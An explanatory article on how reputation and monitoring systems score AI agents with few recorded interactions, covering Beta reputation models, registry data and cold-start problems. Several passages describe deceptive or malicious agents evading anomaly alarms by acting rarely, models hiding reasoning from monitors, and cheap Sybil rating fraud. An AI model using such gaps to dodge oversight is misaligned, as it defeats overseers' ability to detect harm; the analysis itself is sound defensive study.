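# How monitoring systems treat AI agents that rarely interact or leave little trace

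## What do monitoring systems record about an agent, and how often is the record thin?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own. It may search the web, write and run code, operate other software, or buy and sell services. Companies run agents inside their own networks, and agents from different companies also interact on open platforms where neither side knows the other. Few people have time to read everything an agent does, so platforms, companies and other agents mostly use scores computed from its past behaviour to decide how far to trust it.

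Those scores depend on past behaviour, and many agents have hardly any. A *low-interaction agent* is one with few recorded interactions, and an *honest isolate* is a low-interaction agent that behaves well. An honest isolate may lose work or come under suspicion only because its record is short, while a deceptive agent may escape notice by doing very little. Both problems could occur at once, since different systems use different scores.

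### Reputation, anomaly and trust scores

A *reputation score* is a number computed from other parties' ratings or from the outcomes of past interactions. Online marketplaces have long scored sellers this way. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes how users generally accumulate a score through behaviour, contributions and feedback from peers, with the system pooling the community's opinions. The platform usually computes the score, though anyone can do so on a public ledger. The score is mostly used to choose who gets a job.

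An *anomaly score* measures how far an agent's behaviour departs from a *baseline*, the record of normal behaviour for that agent or its peers. The organisation that runs the agent typically computes the score as part of its security, and doesn't need anyone to have rated the agent. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, for example, monitors the accounts that agents use on a company's systems. It learns each agent's normal activity and flags departures, such as more sign-ins than usual or access to resources that the agent doesn't usually touch. It also flags failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, which doesn't require a long history. It uses these detections to assign a risk level of low, medium or high, and Microsoft supplies a default policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents.

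A *trust score* is the number a system uses to decide whether to grant access. Designers often build it from reputation, anomaly and identity signals. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An operator can supply all of these on the first day except the evidence of past behaviour, which takes time to build up.

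A language model can also do the judging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. If the monitor finds something worrying, it can trigger automated safeguards or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

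These scores matter only where somebody sets a cut-off. An *access threshold* is the score an agent must reach before it gets work or permissions. An *alarm threshold* is the score at which a system flags, investigates or blocks it. An empty record can keep an agent from getting access, but it can also keep the agent from setting off an alarm. For example, a marketplace that hides every agent averaging under four stars, and treats missing ratings as zero, will hide a new agent. But if a security team gets an alert only when an anomaly score passes 0.8, and every agent starts at zero, the same agent sets off no alert until it has done enough to stand out, even if it means harm.

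### A good record and a long record

An agent that has done three jobs, all of them well, has a success rate of 100%. An agent that has done 1,000 jobs, 970 of them well, has a success rate of 97%. Few people would hire the first agent over the second on that basis. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of getting three jobs right in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), but practically no chance of getting 970 right out of 1,000.

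The number of interactions that a score rests on is its *evidence count*, and it is a separate quantity from how good the score is. When the evidence count is low, much of the score may come from the *prior*, which is whatever the system assumes about an agent before it has seen any behaviour. (One common formula, built on the Beta probability distribution, starts at the prior and lets each outcome pull the score away from it.)

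Some methods keep the uncertainty visible. Song and Barber describe models that treat trust as a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. These work well with sparse interactions, though somebody has to choose the prior. Subjective logic splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. An agent with no recorded interactions gets (0, 0, 1), while an agent with a long and evenly mixed record gets something close to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Reducing each opinion to a single number can give 0.5 for both, which makes an unknown agent look the same as one known to fail half the time.

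### Five ways for a record to be thin

The simplest case is a new agent, which has no ratings and no baseline because it has just joined. It will acquire both over time if someone gives it work.

The record of a specialist agent that people rarely need grows much more slowly. An agent that checks customs paperwork for live reptiles might do two jobs a year, both perfectly, and its record would stay short for as long as it exists.

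A dormant agent has a history, but it stopped some time ago and may describe an older version of the software. Dormancy seems to be very common on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents that post, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (2026) followed 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, and found that 92.7% had stopped before the end of a 40-day window. The study counted an agent as stopped after only two days of silence, so some may only have paused.

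Some agents have few counterparties, though they may deal with them often. Researchers often represent dealings between agents as an interaction graph, which links any two agents that have dealt with each other. An agent's *degree* is the number of other agents it is linked to. A hundred good reports from one customer are weaker evidence than a hundred from different customers, because the one customer may be easy to please or an accomplice. On Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 72.5% of agents posted in only one community and 3.1% in five or more. These figures are at best a rough guide to degree, because one community can have many members. The same paper measured reciprocity, the share of links that ran in both directions, at 4.1%.

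An agent can also do a lot of work that the logs barely record. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to AISI's December 2026 findings and 凤凰网科技's account of them, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A monitor that uses only the evidence count can't distinguish these cases, because the customs specialist after a year and a newcomer after an afternoon may both have two interactions on file.

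### What can go wrong

*Cold start* is the problem of scoring an agent that has no history yet. For example, if a marketplace sorts agents by rating, a new bookkeeping agent without a rating appears on the last page, where no customer finds it, so it never earns one.

A *false positive* is an honest agent wrongly flagged. For example, a payroll agent that sits idle for eleven months and then signs in 400 times in one afternoon to file tax forms could be flagged because its activity spiked above its usual baseline. In Microsoft's product, an administrator can investigate and then mark the agent as safe, which clears the risk and directs the system to avoid flagging similar activity, but the forms may be late by then.

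A missed detection, the opposite of a false alarm, occurs when the system fails to flag an agent that is doing harm. An agent that copies a single customer file in its first week may well go unnoticed, because the detector has no usual pattern to compare with and one file is too small an increase in activity to stand out.

*Sybil identities* are many identities secretly run by one party. For example, the owner of a mediocre agent could open fifty reviewer accounts and give the agent five stars from each. The system would then record fifty reviews, none of them independent. Song and Barber list Sybil attacks, along with collusion and fake reviews, as weaknesses of reputation models. When identities are easy to create, they also allow *whitewashing*, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

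Plenty of people run many agents, which is not fraud in itself. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The number of agents can therefore be a very poor estimate of the number of independent parties.

### Thin records in the ERC-8004 registries

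The best data on how common thin records are comes from ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read). It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent. The Reputation Registry stores feedback, which any account other than the agent's owner or operator can submit as a number with short tags for what it measures. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

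Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch on each chain (29 January 2026 on Ethereum, 3 February on the other two) to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three, so they could study only reputation. The data cover 173,473 registered agents, which is not all of them, since Jin and Chen (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, analysed 386,665 identities under the same standard.

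The table gives the main figures from Xiong and colleagues, with the share of agents rated worked out from their counts.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share rated | 4.8% | 4.8% | 56.1% |
| Mean feedback records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal of Sybil reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
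| Median cost of faking a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three chains, four out of five registered agents had never received a rating, and those with ratings had only a handful each. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) also found little feedback, with records for 628 of the first 10,000 agents on that chain. Those agents had 980 feedback records in total, and one address had submitted 65.8% of them.

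Base's feedback looks much better than that of the other two chains until the Sybil reviewers are removed. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's account, and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. The method flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC. Without their feedback, most rated agents on BSC and Base had nothing left to compute a score from, and only about 6,000 of the 173,473 agents across the three chains (3.5%) still had any feedback. However, the method might link two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange, so the true loss could be somewhat smaller.

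The fakery is no surprise at these prices. Submitting feedback costs only the network's transaction fee, and the registry's own summary function takes a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, on a scale that tops out at 100. To lift its average to a target *τ*, an attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. With 2 ratings that average 80, reaching 90 takes 2 fake ones. With 200 ratings that average 80, it takes 200. So thin records are the cheapest to forge, and most records here are thin: on each chain one fake rating was enough for the median agent, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

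Even a long record doesn't protect an agent in the registry as it stands, because the contract puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. Honest feedback is also hard to identify, because on every chain at least 98.7% of feedback records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The money at stake is small, but an attack costs far less. Among Base agents with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the price of a fake rating.

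Most registrations are placeholders, often with no working agent behind them, so the 139,000 unrated agents are not necessarily honest agents that had yet to find a customer. On Ethereum 53% of agents never had a link to a description file, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Just 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. A rating doesn't show that an agent works, since 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no description file.

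A fairer test counts only the agents that declare a service. Xiong and colleagues found ratings for 253 of these on Ethereum, 519 on BSC and 4,495 on Base. Going by their rounded percentages, that is roughly a quarter of such agents on Ethereum, one in seven on BSC and three in five on Base. Without the Sybil feedback, only about one in ten across the three chains still has ratings, so thin records are normal even among agents that declare a service. Some of the other nine in ten must be honest agents with little or no interaction, but we can't count them from the registry because anyone can declare a service without providing it.

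Moltbook shows a similar pattern, with posts in place of ratings. Only about 12% of its registered agents posted or commented during data collection for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. In an early crawl, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that 67.6% of the accounts that had posted had done so exactly once. The figure was 28.5% in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a later and larger collection, probably because agents had had more time to post again. The archive also gives agents risk scores, but it excludes the 50,194 agents with fewer than two posts from scoring, on the ground that a single post is too little to go on.

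## What score does a reputation system give an agent it has hardly seen?

Four out of five agents in the ERC-8004 registries have no ratings, but a marketplace that sorts or filters by score still needs a number for each of them. Different designers have set that number at the middle of the scale, at zero, or at the top. The starting value matters less as outcomes come in, and the Beta reputation model can be used to calculate how quickly.

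### The Beta model

Suppose an agent succeeds at each job with some fixed probability *p*. Others don't know *p* and see only the agent's *r* successes and *s* failures. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed tracking how plausible each value of *p* between 0 and 1 is. They designed the model for online trade, and several newer systems for AI agents build on it.

The model starts from a uniform prior, which means that every success rate is equally plausible before the first job. If the true rate is *p*, a given run of *r* successes and *s* failures has probability *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the new plausibility of each *p* is the old one times this probability, rescaled so that the total is 1. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters

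*α* = *r* + 1 and *β* = *s* + 1.

Each success adds one to *α* and each failure adds one to *β*, in whatever order they come. The score is the mean of the distribution:

mean = *α* / (*α* + *β*) = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

An agent with no history gets 1/2, and a single success lifts it to 2/3. In effect, every agent arrives with one success and one failure already on file. The spread around the mean is

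standard deviation = √( mean × (1 − mean) / (*α* + *β* + 1) )

which is 0.29 for a newcomer and shrinks as evidence builds up.

Of the two agents from earlier, the Beta model gives the one with three good jobs out of three a score of 0.80 and the one with 970 out of 1,000 a score of 0.97, which reverses the order of their raw success rates.

The mean doesn't show how uncertain the score is. A record of three successes out of three has a mean of 0.80, and so does Jøsang and Ismail's own example of seven successes and one failure. The standard deviation is 0.16 for the first record and 0.12 for the second, but a customer who sees only the mean can't tell them apart.

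Jøsang and Ismail also include an optional rule that discounts feedback according to the rater's own reputation. Praise from a rater with three good reports and no bad ones counts as half a success, and praise from a rater with no record counts as nothing. The rule makes fake reviewers less useful, but two honest newcomers who deal only with each other will stay at a score of 0.5 however many jobs they do.

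### Uncertainty as a separate number

Subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, is another way of writing the same model. For *r* successes and *s* failures, the three parts are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Three successes out of three give (0.6, 0, 0.4), and seven out of eight give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), so the two records that both scored 0.80 now have different values.

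To produce a single score, a system adds a fraction of the uncertainty to the belief. *Belief Calculus* calls that fraction the base rate and defines it as the belief held in the absence of evidence. A base rate of 0.5 gives exactly the Beta mean: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, and 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80. If the operator has reason to think only one newcomer in five is any good, it can set the base rate at 0.2. The three-job agent's score then drops to 0.68 and the eight-job agent's to 0.74, while the score of an agent with 1,000 jobs hardly changes. The operator's assumption therefore has a weight in the final score equal to the uncertainty, which is 100% for a newcomer, 40% after three jobs and 0.2% after 1,000.

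Cairn, a system in which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use, keeps the two numbers apart. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, made it a requirement that users can distinguish an unrated agent from an average one. Cairn computes the Beta mean along with a confidence

*c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)

where *n* is the amount of recent evidence. An unrated agent has a mean of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which Chard and colleagues interpret as "no signal".

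Cairn also publishes a single composite score, *c* × mean + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, in which a thin record counts against a good agent twice. The prior pulls the mean towards 0.5, and the confidence term pulls the composite closer still. Three perfect ratings give a mean of 0.80 but a composite of 0.65. The same adjustments protect agents from a single hostile review, since one rating of zero lowers a newcomer's composite only from 0.5 to 0.458.

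### Eight jobs or 28

Suppose a marketplace gives important work only to agents with a score of at least 0.9. A new agent completes *n* small trial tasks without failing. How large must *n* be?

If the score is the Beta mean, the condition is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.9, which holds when *n* is at least 8.

A more cautious marketplace could score an agent by its lower 5% bound, the success rate that the agent exceeds with 95% probability given its record. For an agent with *n* successes and no failures, the probability that its true rate lies below *x* is *x*ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a bound of 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which doesn't reach 0.9 until *n* = 28.

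| Successes, no failures | Mean | Lower 5% bound | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

An honest agent that succeeds 95% of the time is good enough for this marketplace, but it has only a 24% chance of succeeding 28 times in a row (0.95²⁸), compared with 66% for eight in a row. Requiring 28 successes does keep out more weak agents. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time should fail the test, but it has a 27% chance of completing eight jobs without a mistake, compared with 1% for 28.

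A failure delays the good agent but doesn't exclude it permanently. After one failure it needs 17 successes under the mean rule, or 44 under the lower bound. Each further failure adds nine successes to the requirement under the mean rule. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time averages 19 successes per failure, so it eventually qualifies if it has enough work. The customs specialist with two jobs a year would need four years without a failure under the mean rule and fourteen under the lower bound.

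The right rule depends on how much harm a bad job can do. If the customer can get a refund, eight trial jobs seem plenty. If the agent will be moving a company's money, 28 doesn't seem excessive. But if the marketplace applies either rule to every job, newcomers have no way to earn their first success.

### Starting in the middle, at zero or at the top

A seemingly neutral starting score of 0.5 can admit or exclude every newcomer, depending on the access threshold. They all get in if the threshold is 0.4, but none do if it is 0.6.

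EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts newcomers at zero. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to reduce the number of fake files that peers (the computers in the network) downloaded from each other. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces any negative balance with zero, then divides by the total so that its ratings add up to one. Call the result *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of peer *i*'s trust that goes to peer *j*. The global trust of peer *j* is then

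*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ

where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1, and *p*ⱼ is above zero only for a few peers that the designers trust from the outset. In words, a peer earns trust from the peers it has served, in proportion to how trusted they are themselves.

A newcomer has served nobody, so its trust is zero. A peer that has uploaded only fake files also has zero trust, because the system replaces negative balances with zeros. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't distinguish a stranger from a peer with a bad record. Even good uploads don't help if they all went to peers with zero trust, because the system weights each peer's rating by that peer's own trust. The discounting rule above has the same problem, which would affect an honest agent whose only customers are other newcomers.

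Kamvar and colleagues set some requests aside because newcomers might otherwise never get a first chance. In their probabilistic version, a peer usually chooses among those that answer its request in proportion to their trust, but 10% of the time it chooses one whose trust is zero. Known cheats also have zero trust, so newcomers share this 10% with them. If 50 zero-trust peers answer a request, each has a 0.2% chance of getting it. The only reason they give for choosing 10% is their experience.

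They also simulated a network of 20 honest peers to see how work would spread. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted peer available, one peer was on course to handle virtually every request it could answer. It was a different peer in each run, which suggests that early luck determined which one. With the probabilistic rule, the same peer handled 8% of downloads. The two rules were equally good at suppressing fake files in their measurements, so giving newcomers a chance seems to have let through few, if any, extra fake files.

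In Cairn's simulations, a strict reputation threshold made the system much worse at detecting bad agents. Chard and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which agent gets a task, in a population that included agents that always answered wrongly. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every bad agent and accuses no good ones. Random choice scored 1.00, and choice in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. A hard filter, which sent tasks only to agents with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, scored 0.07 because it kept agents from getting the tasks that would have produced their ratings. Under these settings an agent needed two full ratings to reach a confidence of 0.2, so the filter also excluded any honest agent that nobody had tried.

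DynaTrust, a defence for teams of AI agents, takes the opposite approach and starts each agent at full trust, a score of 1.0. This doesn't penalise honest newcomers, but it gives a harmful one full access when it first acts.

### A guaranteed place in the ranking

AgentRank-UC promises newcomers something better than zero. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, designed it to rank AI agents by both usage and competence, using a method close to the one Google first used for web pages. Imagine a visitor who moves from agent to agent by following past calls. With probability *α* (a new constant here, unrelated to the Beta parameter) the visitor follows a call, and otherwise jumps to an agent drawn at random from a prior *v*. An agent's usage rank *x* is the share of time the visitor spends there:

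*x*ⱼ = *α* Σᵢ *P*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) *v*ⱼ

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s calls that go to agent *j*. The competence rank *y* works the same way, with links weighted by how well the calls turned out and a separate prior *w*. The final rank multiplies the two, as *x*ᵍ*y*¹⁻ᵍ for some *g* between 0 and 1, and rescales so that all ranks add up to one.

Newcomers keep a positive rank. The first term in the equation can't be negative, so *x*ⱼ is at least (1 − *α*)*v*ⱼ, which is above zero whenever the prior is. The same holds for *y*ⱼ. An agent's final rank is the product of *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ, so it can't be zero. Krishanamachari and Rajesh call this cold-start fairness.

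The guarantee is very weak in a large market. If both ranks follow links 85% of the time and both priors are uniform, the minimum rank is 15% of an average agent's share. With the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues counted, that is 0.15 / 173,473, or slightly less than one part in a million. A marketplace that handed out a million jobs in proportion to rank would give the newcomer about 0.9 of a job. If it showed customers only the top 20 agents, the newcomer would get no jobs, which the theorem allows.

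The proof also requires a positive prior for every agent. Krishanamachari and Rajesh allow operators to give verified agents larger priors, which lowers the floor for everyone else. Each identity gets its own floor, so a party that registers 1,000 identities under a uniform prior gets 1,000 floors, while an honest agent gets one.

Multiplying the two ranks creates a further problem for good newcomers. An agent with outstanding benchmark results but no customers might have competence ten times the average and usage at the floor of 0.15 times the average. With equal weights, its combined rank before rescaling is √(10 × 0.15) ≈ 1.2 times the average, while an agent at three times the average on both gets 3. Krishanamachari and Rajesh intend this, and describe the formula as penalising agents that are "excellent-but-undiscovered". But they also suggest that customers should sometimes pick an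 agent at random, which would probably help newcomers more than the theorem does.

### An experiment on starting reputations

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether the starting value changes how agents behave. Its method, COOPER, simultaneously trains agents to rate each other and to act on the ratings. Nobody tells the agents what a high rating means, and their only feedback is the reward from the game.

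In the game, one agent can pay 0.3 to give another 0.5. Everyone does better if everyone pays, but each agent does even better by keeping its money. Ten agents met in random pairs and passed ratings along a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few. Ratings ran from −1 to +1. Song and colleagues varied only the rating that all agents started each episode with.

| Starting reputation | Share of cooperative choices |
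|---|---|
| 0 | 0.726 |
| −1 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.48 |
| +1 | 0.38 |

Starting every agent at full trust did worst, behind even starting every agent at full distrust. Song and colleagues conjecture that this is because ratings that start at the top can only fall, and once they have all fallen a little, they are too similar for agents to tell good partners from bad. With a start at −1, cooperators' ratings can rise, and with a start at 0, ratings can move in either direction.

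This is some evidence for a neutral start, but the experiment was very different from a marketplace. All ten agents started together at the same value, so it doesn't show what happens to one newcomer among agents with established records. The number of agents also mattered about as much as the starting value. With a neutral start and the same amount of training, cooperation fell from 0.726 among 10 agents to 0.398 among 30 and 0.336 among 60.

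The learned ratings could also be strange. On a fully connected network, an agent lowered its partner's rating by about 1 when it cooperated and raised it by about 1 when it defected, which allowed pairs of agents to alternate between cooperating and defecting. A high rating in such a system doesn't mean what a customer would assume, so the ranking of starting values may not carry over to systems where people define the scale.

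### What happens to the score of an idle agent

It is hard to decide whether a dormant agent's score should change, because its operator may have replaced its software in the meantime. If nothing has changed, the old record is as informative as ever.

The original Beta system has an optional forgetting factor that multiplies all earlier feedback by a number between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives. An idle agent receives no ratings, so its score doesn't change. The factor also limits how high a score can go. At 0.7, even an endless run of successes adds up to only 3.3 effective successes, for a maximum mean of 0.81, so no agent could pass the 0.9 threshold.

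Newer systems apply decay by clock time or rounds, and they differ in what decays. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, with a bottom tier for newcomers. While an agent is inactive, the protocol shrinks both Beta parameters by the same proportion, which keeps the mean constant but reduces the evidence behind it. Cairn shrinks only the evidence above the prior, so *α* and *β* drift back to 1 and the score to 0.5. Chard and colleagues set the half-life at three days.

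The table applies both rules to an agent with 28 successes and no failures, using Cairn's half-life for each so that they are comparable.

| Days idle | Johnson's rule: mean | Johnson's rule: *α* + *β* | Cairn: composite | Cairn: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

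Under Johnson's rule, a system that checks only the mean will keep admitting the agent indefinitely, while one that checks the lower bound will detect the loss of evidence. This agent's lower bound had only just cleared 0.9, and with the decay rate in Johnson's simulations (about 1% per round), it would drop below 0.9 again within ten rounds.

Johnson's rule shrinks the prior along with everything else, so a long-idle agent returns with less weight behind its score than a newcomer, whose parameters add up to 2. After ten half-lives (30 days in the table, or about 690 rounds at Johnson's own rate), one failure would take the mean from 0.97 to 0.03, whereas a newcomer with one failure gets 0.33. After the same idle period, an agent with 28 straight failures would jump from 0.03 to 0.97 with a single success. Johnson's protocol has a minimum score for contributing, which might prevent such an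 agent from earning that success, and a cap on voting weight would limit what it gained. Cairn avoids the problem by leaving the prior out of the decay.

But Cairn's rule heavily penalizes agents that work rarely. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3, and the agent in the table would fall below that threshold after about 13 days. With ten times as many ratings, it would last only ten days longer. An agent that receives one perfect, full-weight rating every week peaks at a confidence of 0.29, so Cairn never recommends it. To maintain a composite score of 0.9, an agent needs about five perfect ratings a day.

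These figures follow from the three-day half-life, which an operator could lengthen. A short half-life is reasonable for a web service that may break overnight, but much less so for a specialist whose software hasn't changed in a year. Anyone who asks Cairn about a particular agent gets both its score and the confidence in that score, so a customer who already knows the specialist can still find it.

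Forgetting also helps agents with bad records. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, some agents behaved well at first and then turned bad. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period and sent them little work afterwards. But with few new ratings, the evidence against them faded, and they returned to the pool and received tasks again. They did more harm before the system flagged them a second time.

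## Are agents with thin records scored too low, or only less accurately?

Most of the formulas described so far give newcomers a low or middling score, but a low score can be correct. People may call a score biased when it is noisy, when it is too low on average, or when it is correct but falls below a threshold that triggers worse treatment. An operator who confuses these problems is likely to choose the wrong fix.

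### Three meanings of bias

A *noisy* score is often wrong, but not consistently in one direction. Suppose a marketplace scores agents by their raw success rate. After its first job, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will have a score of 100% four times out of five, and 0% otherwise. These scores average 80%, but neither is close to it. The score tends to become more accurate as the agent completes more jobs.

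Scores are *too low on average* if agents succeed more often than the scores predict. If newcomers succeed 80% of the time and the system starts them all at 0.5, it underrates them as a group by 0.3. The operator can correct this by raising the starting score, without learning anything about individual newcomers.

Scores can also be right on average and still lead to worse treatment. If the system starts the same newcomers at 0.8, their scores are right on average, but a customer who requires a score of at least 0.9 will hire none of them, including those that would have succeeded 95% of the time.

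Noise is hard to avoid with only a handful of observations. *MDForge* (2026) describes a system in which AI experts vote on the design of molecular simulations, and each expert has a Beta score for how well its early votes fit the results. A task allows only five successful runs, so an expert that is right every time gets 6/7, or 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The paper acknowledges that such a score has not converged to the expert's true reliability. The system uses the scores only as a rough guide, to stop an obviously unreliable expert from counting as much as the others.

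Cairn's scores for agents on Moltbook seem to be too low on average. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. 73% of these agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. The overall average was therefore at least 0.53 and probably much higher, but Cairn starts every agent at 0.5. The ratings also counted at half weight, so even three perfect ones would have raised an agent's composite score only to 0.57. Chard and colleagues consider this an honest reflection of how little one can learn from three reviews. That is reasonable, but a prior closer to the population's average would have been just as cautious and more accurate. The error should shrink as ratings accumulate. By the end of Chard and colleagues' simulations, the scores of unreliable agents were within 0.017 of their true success rates on average.

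### One prior, two thresholds

Suppose that agents succeed 80% of the time on average, and that their individual success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2. An operator who knows this can use it as the prior, which amounts to giving every newcomer eight successes and two failures. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the score is

(8 + *r*) / (10 + *r* + *s*)

Agents need a score of at least 0.9 to get important work, and the system flags any agent whose score falls to 0.5 or below. Agents with scores in between can take ordinary jobs.

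Even an agent that always succeeds needs at least 10 interactions to qualify for important work, because its score after *n* interactions is (8 + *n*) / (10 + *n*) and the threshold is 0.9. An agent that always fails scores 8 / (10 + *n*), so it needs at least 6 interactions to fall to 0.5 and set off the alarm.

| Interactions | Highest possible score | Lowest possible score | Agents at 0.9 or above | Agents at 0.5 or below |
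|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 22% | 1.7% |

Under this distribution, 22.5% of agents have a true success rate of at least 90%, and 2% have one below 50%. If each agent has only three interactions, none of the agents in the top group get important work, and none in the bottom group trigger the alarm.

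These scores are still correct on average. If we took every agent with three successes out of three, their true success rates would average 0.85, which is exactly their score. The picture changes if we group agents by how good they really are. For an agent with true success rate *p*, the average score after *n* interactions differs from *p* by

10 × (0.8 − *p*) / (10 + *n*)

After three interactions, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has an average score of 0.83, which is 0.12 too low. One that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.68, which is 0.38 too high. The prior pulls both scores towards 0.8, so a thin record makes good agents look worse than they are and bad agents look better.

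The evidence can take a long time to outweigh the prior. The agent that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 20 interactions before its average score reaches 0.9, and the one that succeeds 30% of the time needs about 15 before its average score falls to 0.5. A malicious agent could do harm five times, which may be as often as it needs to, without setting off the alarm.

The operator could cut the prior's weight from ten interactions to one while keeping its mean at 0.8. A single success would then lift a newcomer to 0.9, and a single failure would drop it to 0.4. This would let in honest newcomers and catch bad agents sooner, but an agent that succeeds half the time would have an even chance of qualifying for important work after one job. The excellent agent would have a 5% chance of setting off the alarm on its first job. The scores would also no longer be correct, because they would treat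 one result as much stronger evidence than it is.

### Unequal accuracy in hiring

Economists studied a similar problem when they asked why employers might pay equally skilled groups of workers differently. In 1972, Edmund Phelps proposed a statistical theory in which employers see only an imperfect measure of each worker's skill. Aigner and Cain worked out its implications in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

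Let *q* be a worker's true skill and *y* a test score equal to *q* plus random noise *u*. If the group's average skill is *m*, and skill and noise both follow normal distributions, the employer's best estimate of *q* is

(1 − *γ*) *m* + *γ* *y*, where *γ* = Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*u*))

The number *γ* measures the test's reliability. If the test is perfect, *γ* is 1 and the employer relies on the score alone. If the test is pure noise, *γ* is 0 and everyone in the group gets the same estimate.

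The Beta score has the same form. With the prior above, *y* is an agent's raw success rate and *γ* is *n* / (*n* + 10), which is 0.23 after three interactions and 0.91 after 100.

Phelps assumed that Black workers had lower average skill than white workers. Aigner and Cain found this odd because they took discrimination to mean unequal pay for equal skill. They instead considered two groups with the same average skill, one of which had noisier test scores. Employers give noisier scores less weight, so high scorers in that group earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, while low scorers earn more than their counterparts. These effects cancel out and average pay is the same, so noise alone doesn't make the group worse off.

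The same is true of agents. An agent with a perfect record scores 0.98 after 100 jobs but only 0.85 after three. An agent that has failed two-thirds of its jobs scores 0.38 after 99 jobs but 0.69 after three. If customers paid in proportion to score, agents with thin records would earn as much on average as agents with long ones.

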